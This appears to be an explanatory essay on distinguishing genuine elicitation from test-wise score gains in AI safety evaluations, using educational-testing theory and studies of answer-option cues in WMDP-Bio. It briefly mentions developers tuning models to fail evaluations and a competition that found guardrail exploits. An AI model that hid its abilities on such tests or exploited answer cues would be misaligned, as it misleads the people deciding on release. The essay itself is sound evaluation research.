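# Distinguishing genuine elicitation from test-wise gains in AI safety evaluations

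## What separates drawing out an ability from being good at the test?

AI safety evaluations are tests that developers, governments and outside organisations run on AI models to learn whether a model could do serious harm, and whether it would. Most of these models are large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text and then answer in text or, when connected to software tools, carry out tasks on a computer. A capability test gives the model tasks, such as answering multiple-choice questions about virology or breaking into a practice network, and counts its successes. A behaviour test puts the model in a situation where it could deceive someone or go along with a harmful request, and records what it does.

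Companies and regulators act on evaluation results. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for handling dangerous abilities, sets one of its thresholds at the ability to give people with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI has committed not to release a model that reaches this threshold until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A score that is too high or too low could therefore lead to the wrong decision about release.

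### Why evaluators do not test a model as it comes

A model that fails when someone simply types in a question may well succeed when they ask it differently. Elicitation is work on prompts, tools or training that aims to make a model show an ability or tendency it already has. The methods in the UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* include prompting the model to break a task into steps, giving it access to a command line or the internet, generating several answers and keeping the best, and building a "scaffold", a program that guides the model through repeated rounds of work. The institute compares the possible performance gain to that from using five to twenty times more computing power in training.

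METR (2024), a nonprofit that tests advanced models, gives three reasons for active elicitation in its guidelines. First, someone may modify the model after the test, which is easy if the developer publishes it or a thief steals it. Second, even if nobody can retrain the model, a wide release exposes it to many users and prompts, and evaluators can't easily set an upper limit on what clever prompting will find. Third, an outside evaluator may worry that the developer has adjusted the model to fail the test's particular tasks while keeping most of the ability, and active elicitation makes this harder to do.

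Determined users can already get past the safeguards on deployed models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a competition that found more than 60,000 exploits against the safety guardrails of 19 AI systems in production. It treats the worst behaviour found in an assessment as only a lower bound on the worst harm the model could do. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers requires elicitation. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), signatories must use at least state-of-the-art methods, minimise under-elicitation, and match both the skills of likely misusers and the way people will use the model. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI abilities, argues that a claim about what a model can do applies only to one testing configuration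 if it doesn't describe the prompts and tools used.

Evaluators make changes until the score rises, and they tend to take the rise as a sign that they had been underestimating the model. They are often right, but some changes raise the score by helping the model exploit the test, and evaluators can't tell the difference from the score alone.

### Scores and constructs

Educational testing ran into this problem long before AI did, and the account that carries over best comes from Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service. *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) separates the score from the construct, the ability or tendency that the testers want to measure. A score on a chemistry paper is only one of many possible signs of chemistry knowledge and should not be equated with it. For Messick, validity belongs to how people interpret and use a score, not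 to the test itself, so the same test can support one conclusion and fail to support another. He had already argued in a book-length report, *Validity* (1987), that construct validity is the only type of validity and that establishing it takes several lines of evidence.

A test is too narrow if it leaves out important parts of the construct, as a hacking test would if it consisted only of questions about terminology. Messick called this construct underrepresentation. A test can also produce systematic differences in scores that come from something other than the construct, which he called construct-irrelevant variance. He thought that both faults affect every assessment to some degree, often at the same time.

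Systematic errors, unlike random ones, do not tend to cancel over enough questions. In *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, Jo and Wilson (2025) write a model's score on a question as the sum of its underlying ability, noise, and three separate shifts caused by the phrasing, the settings (such as how much randomness the evaluator allows in the output), and the surrounding context. Repeating the same test averages away only the noise. Theories of human testing treat errors as random, which Jo and Wilson find somewhat reasonable for people but wrong for current AI systems.

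Messick's vocabulary already appears in the AI literature. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which concerns trials of people working with AI tools, lists superficial fluency and verbosity as sources of irrelevant variance, because the tool can raise a person's grade without improving their skill.

Messick then divides irrelevant variance into two kinds. Construct-irrelevant difficulty is a feature of the test, unrelated to the construct, that makes scores too low. His example is a test of subject knowledge with such heavy reading demands that poor readers fail questions whose answers they know. Construct-irrelevant easiness makes scores too high, either because the format of a question gives the answer away or because the material happens to be familiar, as when a musician in a sight-reading exam gets a piece they have practised for months.

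Irrelevant difficulty and irrelevant easiness both have close counterparts in AI testing. METR describes a class of "spurious" failures that are a form of irrelevant difficulty, such as when a bug cuts off the task instructions, the model refuses on ethical grounds, or it cannot follow simple formatting rules. These failures can lower a score substantially but have little to do with underlying ability. A small amount of training or a bug fix removes them, and the same fix works on nearly all other tasks. Irrelevant easiness can arise when the model has seen the questions and answers during training, or when the question-writers have made the correct option longer than the wrong ones.

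Testwiseness is skill in using the features of a test or testing situation to score well, regardless of knowledge of the subject. Researchers studied it in students for decades before language models took multiple-choice exams. Genuine elicitation removes irrelevant difficulty, while a test-wise gain comes from irrelevant easiness, which the change to the prompt, tools or training either adds or teaches the model to use. Both raise the score, but only the elicited gain lasts when the form of the test changes. A model that can now get its answers across can also do so on other tests, whereas a habit of picking the longest option stops helping once the options are the same length.

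### The same ten points, twice

Suppose a test has 100 questions with four options each. A model knows 40 of the answers but loses 10 of those, because it refuses the question or gives its answer in a form that the marking program cannot read. On the other 60 it guesses, and a blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time, which yields 15 on average. The model scores 30 + 15 = 45. (For simplicity, the refusals and formatting faults strike only questions that the model knows.)

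An evaluator now writes a prompt that fixes the refusals and formatting problems, which recovers the 10 lost answers and raises the score to 55. Then someone adds a hint to pick the longest option when unsure. The longest option is correct often enough on this test to raise the accuracy of guesses from 25% to about 42%, so the 60 guesses yield 25 correct answers instead of 15, and the score rises to 65. Of the 20 points gained since the start, 10 come from elicitation and 10 from test-wise guessing. Neither change increased the number of questions the model is able to answer without guessing.

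| Set-up | Known answers that count | Correct guesses | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model as it comes | 30 | 15 | 45 |
| Formatting prompt only | 40 | 15 | 55 |
| Longest-option hint only | 30 | 25 | 55 |
| Both | 40 | 25 | 65 |

The two middle rows are hard to tell apart by score. Two evaluators could both report a rise from 45 to 55, even though one had recovered lost knowledge and the other had found a flaw in the questions.

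A little algebra makes it plain why the total cannot settle the matter. Among the models of ability that Jo and Wilson survey is one with a "slip" probability, the chance of getting a question wrong despite having the skill, and a "guess" probability, the chance of getting it right without the skill, by luck or by a shortcut. Let m be the share of questions whose answers the model knows, s the slip probability and g the guess probability. Then

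expected score = 100 × [m(1 − s) + (1 − m)g].

At the start m = 0.40, s = 0.25 and g = 0.25, which gives a score of 45. Elicitation lowers s, the longest-option hint raises g, and further training might raise m. With s and g unchanged, a model that learned 20 new answers would also score 55. The score is a single number that depends on three unknowns, so telling them apart takes additional evidence, such as a second version of the test with the cue removed.

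The textbook correction for guessing does not help much. On a four-option test, it subtracts a third of the number of wrong answers from the number of right ones. For the score of 55 from the formatting prompt, this gives 55 − 15 = 40, which is correct. For the score of 65, it gives about 53, which is too high because the formula assumes blind guessing and so counts the points gained from test-wise guessing as knowledge.

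Safety evaluators have some reason to prefer a score that is too high to one that is too low. If the danger line were at 50, testing the model as it comes would have missed a model that belongs above the line, which is the error METR's guidelines mostly guard against. But if the line were at 60, adding the longest-option hint to the formatting prompt would raise the score from 55 to 65 and trigger safeguards for an ability the model lacks. Using the hint alone causes a less obvious problem, because the evaluator sees the score rise to 55, concludes that the elicitation worked, and stops before finding the 10 answers that a more careful user could get out of the model.

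### Irrelevant to what?

The longest-option hint is an easy case because the length of answer options has nothing to do with virology. Many cases are harder, and Messick called the question of what counts as irrelevant variance "a tricky and contentious issue". In his example, skill in communicating mathematical ideas seems irrelevant in a test of mathematical knowledge. But the American National Council of Teachers of Mathematics had defined a broader construct, "mathematical power", which includes communication as well as knowledge, so the same skill is relevant in a test of that construct. For Messick, whether a disputed skill is relevant depends on how good the evidence and arguments are that it belongs to the construct.

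In the AI equivalent, adding "check your answer before you submit it" to the prompt might raise a model's score on a set of programming tasks. Is that gain elicitation?

Whether the gain from a reminder to check counts as elicitation depends on the claim being tested, even when the model, prompt and score are the same. If the claim is that a competent attacker could get the model to do such tasks, the gain counts, because the attacker can type the same reminder. METR lists an agent that submits without checking, with plenty of its budget left, among the spurious failures, and suggests a reminder as one remedy. If the claim is that the model does such work reliably when a novice asks in his or her own words, the gain doesn't count, because remembering to check is part of the claim and the evaluator has done it for the model. The gain then reflects irrelevant easiness, which is help that is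 present in the test but absent in use.

The line can also hurt performance. METR mentions an agent that checks every step so carefully that it exhausts its budget before finishing. It lists this under "tradeoffs", its category for fixes that help on some tasks but may hurt on others. So even for the claim about the attacker, the verdict depends on which tasks the claim covers. METR says its categories are informed guesses that it had not tested by experiment, but the examples show well enough where judgement is needed.

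Nobody can therefore separate genuine gains from test-wise ones until someone has said what the score should show. Jo and Wilson make the more general point that treating a score as evidence of capability already assumes a theory of what being capable means. A developer who dislikes a result could abuse this by redefining what the test was meant to measure until the inconvenient points became irrelevant. The obvious protection is to write down what the score should show before running the test.

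### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Safety claims concern a model's capabilities and dispositions. A model has a capability if it would usually succeed at a task if it tried, barring unfavourable circumstances (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026, *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*). A disposition is what a model tends to do in a stated range of situations. Most AI researchers call this a "propensity", including Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), whose *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* provides materials for measuring 28 propensities, from risk aversion to altruism. A model can have a capability without the corresponding disposition. In Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's example, it may know how to instruct someone in developing a bioweapon but decline to do so.

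Messick's distinction applies to both. He meant his principles to cover any way of observing consistent behaviour or attributes, and his examples include persistence as well as verbal ability.

Capability and disposition also contaminate each other's tests. The definition of capability includes the words "if it tried", so a capability score is reliable only to the extent that the model tried. A refusal reflects the model's disposition, so an evaluator testing virology knowledge should remove it as an irrelevant difficulty. But if the test is whether the model helps would-be poisoners, refusal is what the evaluator needs to measure, and a prompt that removes it spoils the test. Low capability can also distort a test of disposition, because a model too weak to deceive anyone will look honest. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) criticise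 existing behaviour tests for often mixing up a tendency with ability or with refusal. They wrote easy questions for their own tests so that a lack of ability would not hold the model back.

Their work also shows that "a higher score" needs careful interpretation when a test measures dispositions. Their formula for capabilities rises steadily because more of a capability never hurts, while their formula for tendencies rises and then falls because too much of a tendency can hurt. One of their questions offers $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, or a 1% chance of $500, with expected values of $10, $15 and $5. A very cautious model takes the certain $10, a reckless one tries for the $500, and only a model between them picks the best bet, the 50% chance of $30. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues could push models towards either end of such scales with prompts alone. Whether such a prompt uncovers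 a tendency or installs one is a harder question than any the virology exam raises.

Irrelevant easiness in a behaviour test usually makes a model look safer than it is. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young describe an item from TrustLLM, a widely cited set of tests, in which the model plays a babysitter and considers either exposing the child to something potentially lethal or keeping the child safe and entertained. A model can recognise the answer the testers want without having good character, so picking it is a little like picking the longest option on a multiple-choice test. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that answers to such short descriptions are a poor guide to what the same model does as an agent, when it has tools to use and many emails and files to read, though they concede that their evidence is preliminary and the question is still open.

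## What did research on human test-takers learn about testwiseness?

The psychologist Robert Thorndike wrote in 1951 that some people score higher on tests because they are good at judging when to guess and at noticing stray cues. He considered this a lasting trait, so it would raise the same people's scores on test after test and make those scores less valid. Most later researchers took their definition of testwiseness from *An Analysis of Test-Wiseness* by Millman, Bishop and Ebel (1965), which defines it as a capacity, logically independent of knowledge of the subject, to exploit a test or testing situation.

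Researchers agree on little else about what testwiseness is. In *Constructing a New Theoretical Framework for Test Wiseness*, Nguyen (2003) found that some defined it as a narrow skill and others as a broad collection of abilities, and that their names for it, such as "test insight" and "testmanship", varied almost as much.

### Good habits and tricks

Millman, Bishop and Ebel also drew up a taxonomy, which Yang (2000), in *Effects of Test-Wiseness upon Performance on the Test of English*, reprints in full. Half of it lists skills that help on any test. Test-wise people use their time well, for instance by marking skipped questions to return to. They avoid careless errors by reading the directions and checking their answers. They always guess when there is no penalty for wrong answers, and when wrong answers lose marks, they still guess if they can rule out enough options to gain marks on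 average. They reject two options that imply each other, since only one answer can be right, and they sometimes find the answer to one question in another.

The other half depends on knowing the particular test-maker or the purpose of the test. A student may work out what the test-maker had in mind and answer at the level of sophistication the test-maker expects. The student may also exploit the test-maker's habits, such as putting the right answer in the middle or qualifying it more carefully than the wrong ones.

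The questions below illustrate four common cues. The places and events are fictitious, so nobody can know the answers.

| Cue | Question and options | Test-wise choice |
|---|---|---|
| Longest option | The Treaty of Orlen failed because (a) the king died; (b) the harvest was poor; (c) neither side could pay its troops until the spring taxes came in; (d) the army mutinied | c |
| Similar options | Sailors avoided the port of Vash because of its (a) storms; (b) pirates; (c) gales; (d) high winds | b |
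| Absolute words | Tenant farmers in Tarn (a) always paid in silver; (b) never kept any livestock; (c) often paid partly in grain; (d) all lived on the estate | c |
| Overlap with the question | The Halden Grain Act set (a) the width of roads; (b) the price of grain; (c) the dress of priests; (d) the age of marriage | b |

Question-writers tend to make the right answer longer so that nobody can dispute it, which makes length a clue. When only one answer can be right, a test-taker can rule out "storms", "gales" and "high winds" because they occur together, so if one were right, all three would be. Test-wise readers also distrust words like "always" and "never" because they make a statement easy to falsify. Using this cue requires some feel for the context. More than half of the 40 Chinese students Yang interviewed saw nothing suspicious in "all" or "never" when the question was about laws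 or wartime.

The taxonomy puts very different strategies under one name. As Yang notes, using time well and taking care to avoid errors keep people from losing marks for reasons other than ignorance, while guessing, deduction and cue-reading earn them marks beyond what they know for sure. In Messick's terms, careful reading removes irrelevant difficulty, while picking the longest option uses irrelevant easiness. The 1965 list also includes "Check all answers", which is almost the same instruction as the reminder to an AI agent to check its work before submitting. So it isn't enough to say that a gain came from "testwiseness" in this broad sense.

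### Measuring the skill

To measure testwiseness separately from knowledge, researchers needed questions that people could answer only from the cues. Gibb (1964) wrote the first comprehensive test of this kind. It had 70 multiple-choice questions on unfamiliar history, ten for each of seven planted cues, including absurd wrong answers and grammar that fitted only one option. Gibb gave it to 193 college students, and the 101 who had received training in the cues scored significantly higher than the 92 who had not. Sarnacki, in a 1979 review of the field, called it the best available measure. (Sarnacki also objected to definitions that confined testwiseness to multiple-choice tests, on the grounds that it affects other kinds of question as well.)

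Researchers usually check such tests for internal consistency, which has a maximum of 1 and is high when a test's questions tend to rank people in the same order. Gibb reported .90 for the trained students and .72 for the untrained. Harvill (1985), in *Assessing the Test-Wiseness of health science students*, built two parallel 24-question forms with medical content, each with four questions on each of six cues. Among 39 new medical students, internal consistency was .65 for each form and .79 for the two together, and scores on the two forms correlated at .68. Medical and nursing students improved significantly after lessons in test-taking, which is some evidence that the forms measured what Harvill intended.

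Other tests had much lower internal consistency. Rogers and Bateson, two Canadian researchers, found a value of only .37 when 936 final-year school students took their 24-question test in 1991. Tsuchihira (2008), in *The Relationships between Test-Wiseness and the English Listening Test Scores*, found .39 with 67 Japanese university students.

Chance may explain part of this. A test-wise student often rules out two of four options and then guesses between the other two, so even a skilled student gets about half of those questions wrong. There may also be no single skill to measure. Diamond and Evans (1972) tested how well 95 eleven- and twelve-year-olds used five different cues and found low correlations between the cues, from .02 to .33. A child who was good at spotting long answers was not necessarily good at spotting similar ones. Later analyses of college students' results found more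 overlap, and the question is still unsettled.

Tsuchihira also found a correlation of .38 between testwiseness and scores on an English listening test, so either one statistically accounts for about 15% of the variation in the other. Testwiseness may have raised the listening scores, but the options on the testwiseness test were in English, so students with better English may have found both tests easier. Tsuchihira had no separate measure of the students' reading to check this.

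### How much do real exams reward it?

Rogers and Bateson proposed a step-by-step account of what a test-wise student does. The student first tries to answer from knowledge. If that fails, he or she looks for a cue that fits one of the tricks, and if there is no such cue, rules out whatever looks wrong and guesses among the rest. The final score is then a sum:

correct answers = known + blind guesses + answers from cues + educated guesses.

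The examiner meant to count only the known answers. A model with a single "guess" probability lumps the other three together, although they arise in different ways.

Many of the tricks need partial knowledge, meaning knowledge that is relevant but not enough to settle the answer alone. To rule out an absurd option, a test-taker has to know enough to see that it is absurd. One of Yang's questions asked for the meaning of "staggering" in a passage about the American Civil War, and the right answer was "overwhelming". One student who did not know the word eliminated the other three options by thinking about what the passage described. Students with low testwiseness scores used the same trick with less knowledge to draw on. They tried elimination on this question more often than those with high scores (71% against 52%), yet only 29% of them got it right, against 74%.

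This makes it hard to say how much of an educated guess reflects what the test is meant to measure. The student who worked out "overwhelming" understood some of the passage. Yang leaves the question open, saying that how to interpret the score depends on whether the examiner counts partial knowledge as part of what the test should measure.

Yang's study examined whether testwiseness matters on the TOEFL, the Test of English as a Foreign Language, which North American universities use in admissions. In Shanghai, 390 students on a preparation course took a 26-question test of testwiseness and then a full TOEFL practice test under exam rules. Yang and a second judge tried to answer the listening and reading questions from the options alone. A question counted as susceptible to testwiseness only if both judges flagged it and the pattern of the students' answers was consistent with their judgment.

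On that definition, 24 of the 50 listening questions and 32 of the 50 reading questions were susceptible. Students averaged 69.6% on the susceptible listening questions and 62.5% on the rest. In reading, the averages were 80.4% and 76.1%.

Those gaps are weaker evidence than they look. The susceptible questions may just have been easier, as Yang acknowledges. If testwiseness was producing the extra marks, then the students' testwiseness scores should have tracked their results on the susceptible questions more closely than their results on the others. They barely did. The correlation was .30 for both kinds of listening question, and .38 against .34 in reading, a difference too small to be statistically significant. (The testwiseness test was not very consistent, which would have blurred any real difference.)

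Yang then interviewed 23 students with high testwiseness scores and 17 with low ones, asking them to think aloud while re-answering 22 of the TOEFL questions. The high scorers were ahead by at least ten percentage points on 15 of the 22 questions and behind on none. But this lead was almost as common on questions where Yang had identified no cue (5 of 8) as on questions with one (10 of 14). Yang later judged that only three of those eight questions were truly free of cues. The study also had no independent measure of the students' English, so the test-wise students may have known more English as well. The interviews show convincingly that candidates use these strategies on a professionally written test, but they don't measure how many points the strategies are worth.

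In *Effects of Violating Item Construction Principles*, McMorris, Brown and colleagues (1972) wrote two forms of a social studies test and deliberately put a fault in half the questions on each: a cue, a grammatical slip or an answer whose length gave it away. The faults made the questions easier. Because the researchers had planted the faults themselves, this result did not depend on anyone's judgement about which questions were susceptible to testwiseness.

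### An unfair advantage or an unfair handicap?

Some researchers have seen testwiseness as a skill that test-takers need to get an accurate score. Oakland (1972) defined it as the skill that lets people receive a score in line with the abilities being measured. On this view, the scores of people who lack the skill are distorted, and teaching it to them makes the results more valid.

There is a good case for teaching test-taking strategies to all candidates. Researchers studying the TOEFL noticed in 1988 that low-scoring candidates from certain language groups tended to leave questions blank, even though the instructions told them to answer everything and there was no penalty for wrong answers. Suppose two candidates each know the answers to 30 of 50 four-option questions. One leaves the other 20 blank and scores 30, while the other guesses blindly and can expect 35. Their English is equally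 good, and a sentence of advice would close the gap. Under the 1999 American professional standards for testing, testers should explain strategies to everyone beforehand if those strategies are unrelated to the subject and significantly affect performance.

Yang goes further and suggests that if all candidates learned testwiseness, its effect would become roughly constant. I find this less convincing for cues than for blank answers.

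Yang's own participants had all taken lessons in test-taking strategy, yet they still differed widely in how well they used it. Even if everyone were equally skilled, that would make only the ranking of candidates fair. If everyone gains ten points from cues, all the scores are ten points too high, and some candidates may pass a fixed mark when they should have failed. Where cues are the problem, it makes more sense to rewrite the questions. Yang relays a suggestion to offer three options instead of four, because question-writers struggle to think of a third plausible wrong answer.

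### When a rise in scores is real

Training in testwiseness is only one way to raise a score without a matching rise in ability. American schools found others once states began to reward and punish them for their results, as many did in the 1990s. Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton (2001), in *Toward a Framework for Validating Gains Under High-Stakes Conditions*, argued that the usual methods of checking a test's validity were inadequate for judging gains made under this pressure. They proposed a framework for separating meaningful gains from inflated ones, based partly on how teachers had prepared their students.

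Koretz (2015) explains the framework in *Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability*. Teachers can spend more time teaching, work harder or find better methods, all of which produce real learning up to a point. They can also cheat, which produces none. The difficult cases are reallocation and coaching. Reallocation means moving teaching time towards material the test emphasises. Coaching means concentrating on narrow and often incidental details of the test, such as the format of its questions or the wording of its marking scheme.

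Reallocation can inflate a score even if students have learned everything they get right. The National Academies' *Incentives and Test-Based Accountability in Education* (2011) gives the example of a mathematics test that covers three quarters of the subject. Suppose students start with 60% mastery of everything, and their teachers then neglect the untested quarter. Mastery of the tested material rises to 80%, and mastery of the rest falls to 40%. The test score rises by 20 points, but mastery of the whole subject rises by only 10, from 60% to 70%.

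Koretz and colleagues describe this by treating a test as a bundle of "performance elements", each with two weights. The test weight is how much the element affects the score, and the inference weight is how much it matters to the conclusion that people want to draw. In the simplest case, where the elements just add up, let element i improve by d<sub>i</sub>, with test weight t<sub>i</sub> and inference weight v<sub>i</sub>. Then

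inflation = sum of (t<sub>i</sub> − v<sub>i</sub>) × d<sub>i</sub>.

The length of an answer option has an inference weight of zero, so every point that comes from exploiting it is inflation.

Coaching works best when tests are predictable. New York's seventh-grade mathematics standards required students to compare numbers in scientific notation, such as 3 × 10<sup>5</sup> and 7 × 10<sup>4</sup>. Over four years the state asked five questions on this, and four of them presented four numbers and asked for the largest. Koretz points out that a teacher could tell students to pick the number whose small raised figure was largest and, if there was a tie, the one with the largest number in front, so they would get the marks without knowing what an exponent is. But he accepts that practising a format may make students' scores more accurate if it is so strange that it would otherwise hold them back.

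Researchers may suspect that scores are inflated if they know how teachers prepared their students, but they need a second test to measure the inflation. Real learning should show up on any test designed to support similar conclusions, including one that nobody prepared for. Researchers in the United States often use the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a federal survey with low stakes for schools, as this second, or "audit," test.

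Kentucky is a particularly good case because its legislature required the state tests to follow the national assessment's frameworks. Two years after the state introduced its high-stakes programme, fourth-grade reading scores had risen by about three quarters of a standard deviation on the state test. If scores follow a bell curve, that rise would move an average pupil past roughly 77% of the original group. Reading scores on the national assessment had not risen at all. In mathematics, the gains after three years were about four times as large on the state test as on the national one. Kentucky relied mainly on written answers and practical tasks, so getting rid of multiple-choice questions did not solve the problem.

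A gap between scores on two tests doesn't prove inflation, because the tests may cover somewhat different material. In the 1970s, when stakes were low, scores for the same groups of Iowa students fell nearly twice as fast on one standardised test as on another that they took a year later. Koretz therefore treats only a sufficiently large divergence as a sign that inflation is likely. *Source of Lake Wobegon*, a critique of this research, attributes inflation to lax test security, not high stakes. The cause matters a great deal for education policy but less for judging whether a gain is real, because answers leaked from one test would not help on a secure second test.

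Koretz's remedy is to vary the test from year to year, both in the material it samples and in incidental details such as how a question presents its numbers. This variation adds noise and makes it harder to compare one year with the next. But Koretz argues that under pressure, predictable tests yield "more precise but often badly misleading estimates of achievement". Nobody has yet worked out how much variation is enough.

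In *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education*, a chapter in the fifth edition of the handbook *Educational Measurement*, Ho and Polikoff (2025) extend the framework to figures that officials derive from individual scores, such as the percentage of students who pass. They object to validating a test for one purpose and leaving others to worry later about its use in accountability. The rules for derived figures can matter as much as the test. Under one federal rule, a school with 50 of its 100 students at the required level could be counted as meeting a 75% target if five more students reached that level, and California's allowance for statistical uncertainty reduced this to two. A very small amount of coaching, aimed at students just below the required level, could therefore change whether a school met its target.

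### Faking on personality tests

People can be good at taking personality questionnaires, even though the questions have no correct answers. Stricker (1967), in *Test-Wiseness on Personality Scales*, suggested that this skill might involve the abilities to answer consistently in a given role and to judge accurately which answers other people find desirable.

Stricker tested the idea in a longer report from the same year, *"Test-Wiseness" on Personality Scales* (1967). Participants filled in standard personality scales under instructions to "fake good" or "fake bad", and Stricker recorded how far they could shift their scores. Participants also estimated how often people agree with particular statements and how desirable those statements sound, and tried to identify statements that measured the same trait.

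These measures generally did not correlate with each other. People who could shift their scores on request were not reliably better at judging what sounds desirable. This is even clearer evidence against a single skill here than the results from multiple-choice tests. The measures also generally did not correlate with tests of ability, so cleverness does not seem to explain them. They did correlate consistently with scales that detect a tendency to give socially desirable answers.

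Faking widens the problem because people can shift their scores on a personality scale in either direction without any change in their actual tendencies. On a knowledge test, they can do badly on purpose but can't do well just by deciding to. Stricker found only moderate and scattered correlations between the testwiseness measures and the scores people got under ordinary instructions. A psychologist who knows that someone can fake a scale on request still doesn't know whether that person did so when nobody asked.

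## How far can cues in the answer options carry a model on a safety test?

To measure testwiseness in students, Gibb had to write 70 questions that nobody could answer from knowledge. Measuring it in a language model takes less work, because researchers can take an existing test and hide the questions. In this choices-only test, the model sees only the answer options and has to pick one. With four options, it should be right about 25% of the time unless something in the options helps it.

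The method comes from older work on tests of logical inference, in which a program reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) recounts that programs that saw only the second sentence were right about 67% of the time on one such test. Those programs needed training on thousands of examples, whereas *Artifacts or Abduction* (Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger, 2024) found that large language models needed only a prompt with a few examples. It tested four models on three popular tests of science, general knowledge and common sense with the questions hidden. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test, the model clearly beat always choosing the most common answer letter.

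The largest gain, 33 percentage points, came on the common-sense test, where people had written the right answers and a model had written the wrong ones, so differences in style may have revealed which answers were right. The models might also have memorized the tests during training. Balepur and colleagues checked this by showing the question with the correct answer in all four places, so that only a model that remembered the letter could do well. Scores on this and two similar checks stayed close to the baseline.

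### Cues in a test of hazardous biology

The biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP-Bio) has 1,273 four-option questions. Subject experts wrote them to cover knowledge that is harmless in itself but related to biological threats, so that a high score would serve as a warning sign. Developers still use the full test. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives scores of 78.1% to 86.4% for four models as part of the case that the newest adds no unusual risk. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses the chemistry part, with the caution that score differences on a forced-choice knowledge test don't directly establish differences in ability to misuse chemistry.

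Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, found cues in WMDP-Bio's answer options while trying to remove biology knowledge from two small Google models. The longest option was correct in 42% of the questions. Options such as "All of the above" were correct most of the time, and one of the models tended to choose them regardless of the other options. It chose "All of the above" even when that option came first.

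To find questions that a model really knew, researchers put the four options in all 24 possible orders and kept only the 172 questions that the model got right every time. When they hid the question and showed only the options, the model still got 39 of the 172 right in all 24 orders. Shuffling the options can reveal that a model is guessing or favouring a letter, but not that it is favouring the longest option, because the length moves with the option.

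Cues may also distort studies of whether a model has forgotten something. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) describes an attempt to make a model forget the cybersecurity part of WMDP, followed by an attack to undo the forgetting. The correct answer was the longest option on 11 of the 21 questions where the attack raised accuracy (52%), but on only one of the other seven (14%). With so few questions, this is only a hint, but some of the "recovered" knowledge may have been better guessing.

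Some cues would be hard for a question-writer to notice. *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim, 2026) measured how much text in Wikipedia relates to each option in science exams, including university exams in immunopharmacology and biopsychology. Always picking the option with the most related text, without looking at the question, scored up to 9% above random guessing. The amount of related text did not consistently match how recognisable the terms were to people, so a language model, which learns from text, may have a cue that human test-takers mostly lack.

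### Taking out the cue-prone questions

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) made the most thorough attempt to deal with the cues in WMDP-Bio. They wanted to know whether a model would stay ignorant of dangerous biology if developers removed the relevant documents from its training data, so a score that a model could reach without knowledge was a serious problem. By their count, the longest option was correct in 46% of questions, slightly more than Farrell and colleagues found.

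O'Brien and colleagues gave three models the answer options from WMDP-Bio without the questions. Llama 3.3 70B scored 54.67%, Llama 4 Scout 51.38% and OLMo 2 32B 50.12%. Favouring one letter could explain these scores only if that letter were the correct answer to about half the questions. All three models answered the same 405 questions correctly, or 31.81% of the test, whereas independent random guessing would have produced about 20 such questions. The researchers removed the 405 and called the remaining 868 questions WMDP-Bio Robust.

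"Robust" is a fairly modest standard here, since a question meets it if even one of the three models failed to solve it. Subtracting the 405 removed questions from each model's total leaves scores of about 34%, 29% and 27% on the remaining 868, still with the questions hidden. These scores are much closer to chance, but partly because the same models' answers determined which questions were removed.

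O'Brien and colleagues then trained language models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without the biology documents. The "strong" filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list of specialist words. The "weak" filter did the same for most of the training, but in the last phase it used a second program to keep documents that the word list had flagged by mistake. When tested, these models saw the questions as well as the options.

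| Training data | All 1,273 questions | 405 cue-prone questions | 868 other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.79% | 73.33% | 43.20% |
| Weak filter | 41.16% | 56.79% | 33.87% |
| Strong filter | 39.91% | 49.14% | 34.68% |

The unfiltered model scored 52.79%, about the same as the three larger models scored without seeing the questions. It scored 30 points higher on the cue-prone questions than on the rest, though some of that gap may reflect knowledge of biology.

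The weak-filter row shows why that would be wrong. Since blind guessing gives 25%, the sensible comparison is how much of the score above 25% disappeared when the biology did:

cue-prone questions: (73.33 − 56.79) / (73.33 − 25) = 16.54 / 48.33, or about 34%

other questions: (43.20 − 33.87) / (43.20 − 25) = 9.33 / 18.20, or about 51%.

Removing biology documents cut the model's above-chance score on the cue-prone questions by about a third. If cues alone had produced the right answers there, the removal would have had almost no effect. With the weak filter, the model answered 148 fewer questions correctly, including 67 fewer cue-prone ones. A general loss of ability probably doesn't explain the drop, because O'Brien and colleagues saw no decline on tests of unrelated knowledge.

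Both filters lowered scores on the cue-prone questions, which shows that a question can contain a cue and still test knowledge. It is less clear whether these questions depend less on knowledge than the others. The weaker filter removed 34% of the above-chance score on the cue-prone questions and 51% on the rest, but the strong filter removed about 50% and 47%. (The strong filter's reported scores are slightly inconsistent, since the two subset scores imply an overall score of about 39.3%, not 39.91%.) Removing all 405 cue-prone questions makes the test harder to game, but it also discards some questions that test knowledge.

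O'Brien and colleagues also made a second version, which keeps the question and takes away the comparison between options. In this "cloze" format, the model never sees a list. The evaluator presents the question with one answer at a time and calculates how probable the model finds that answer's text. For an answer of n tokens (the words or pieces of words that a model reads), the score is

(1/n) × [log P(token 1) + … + log P(token n)],

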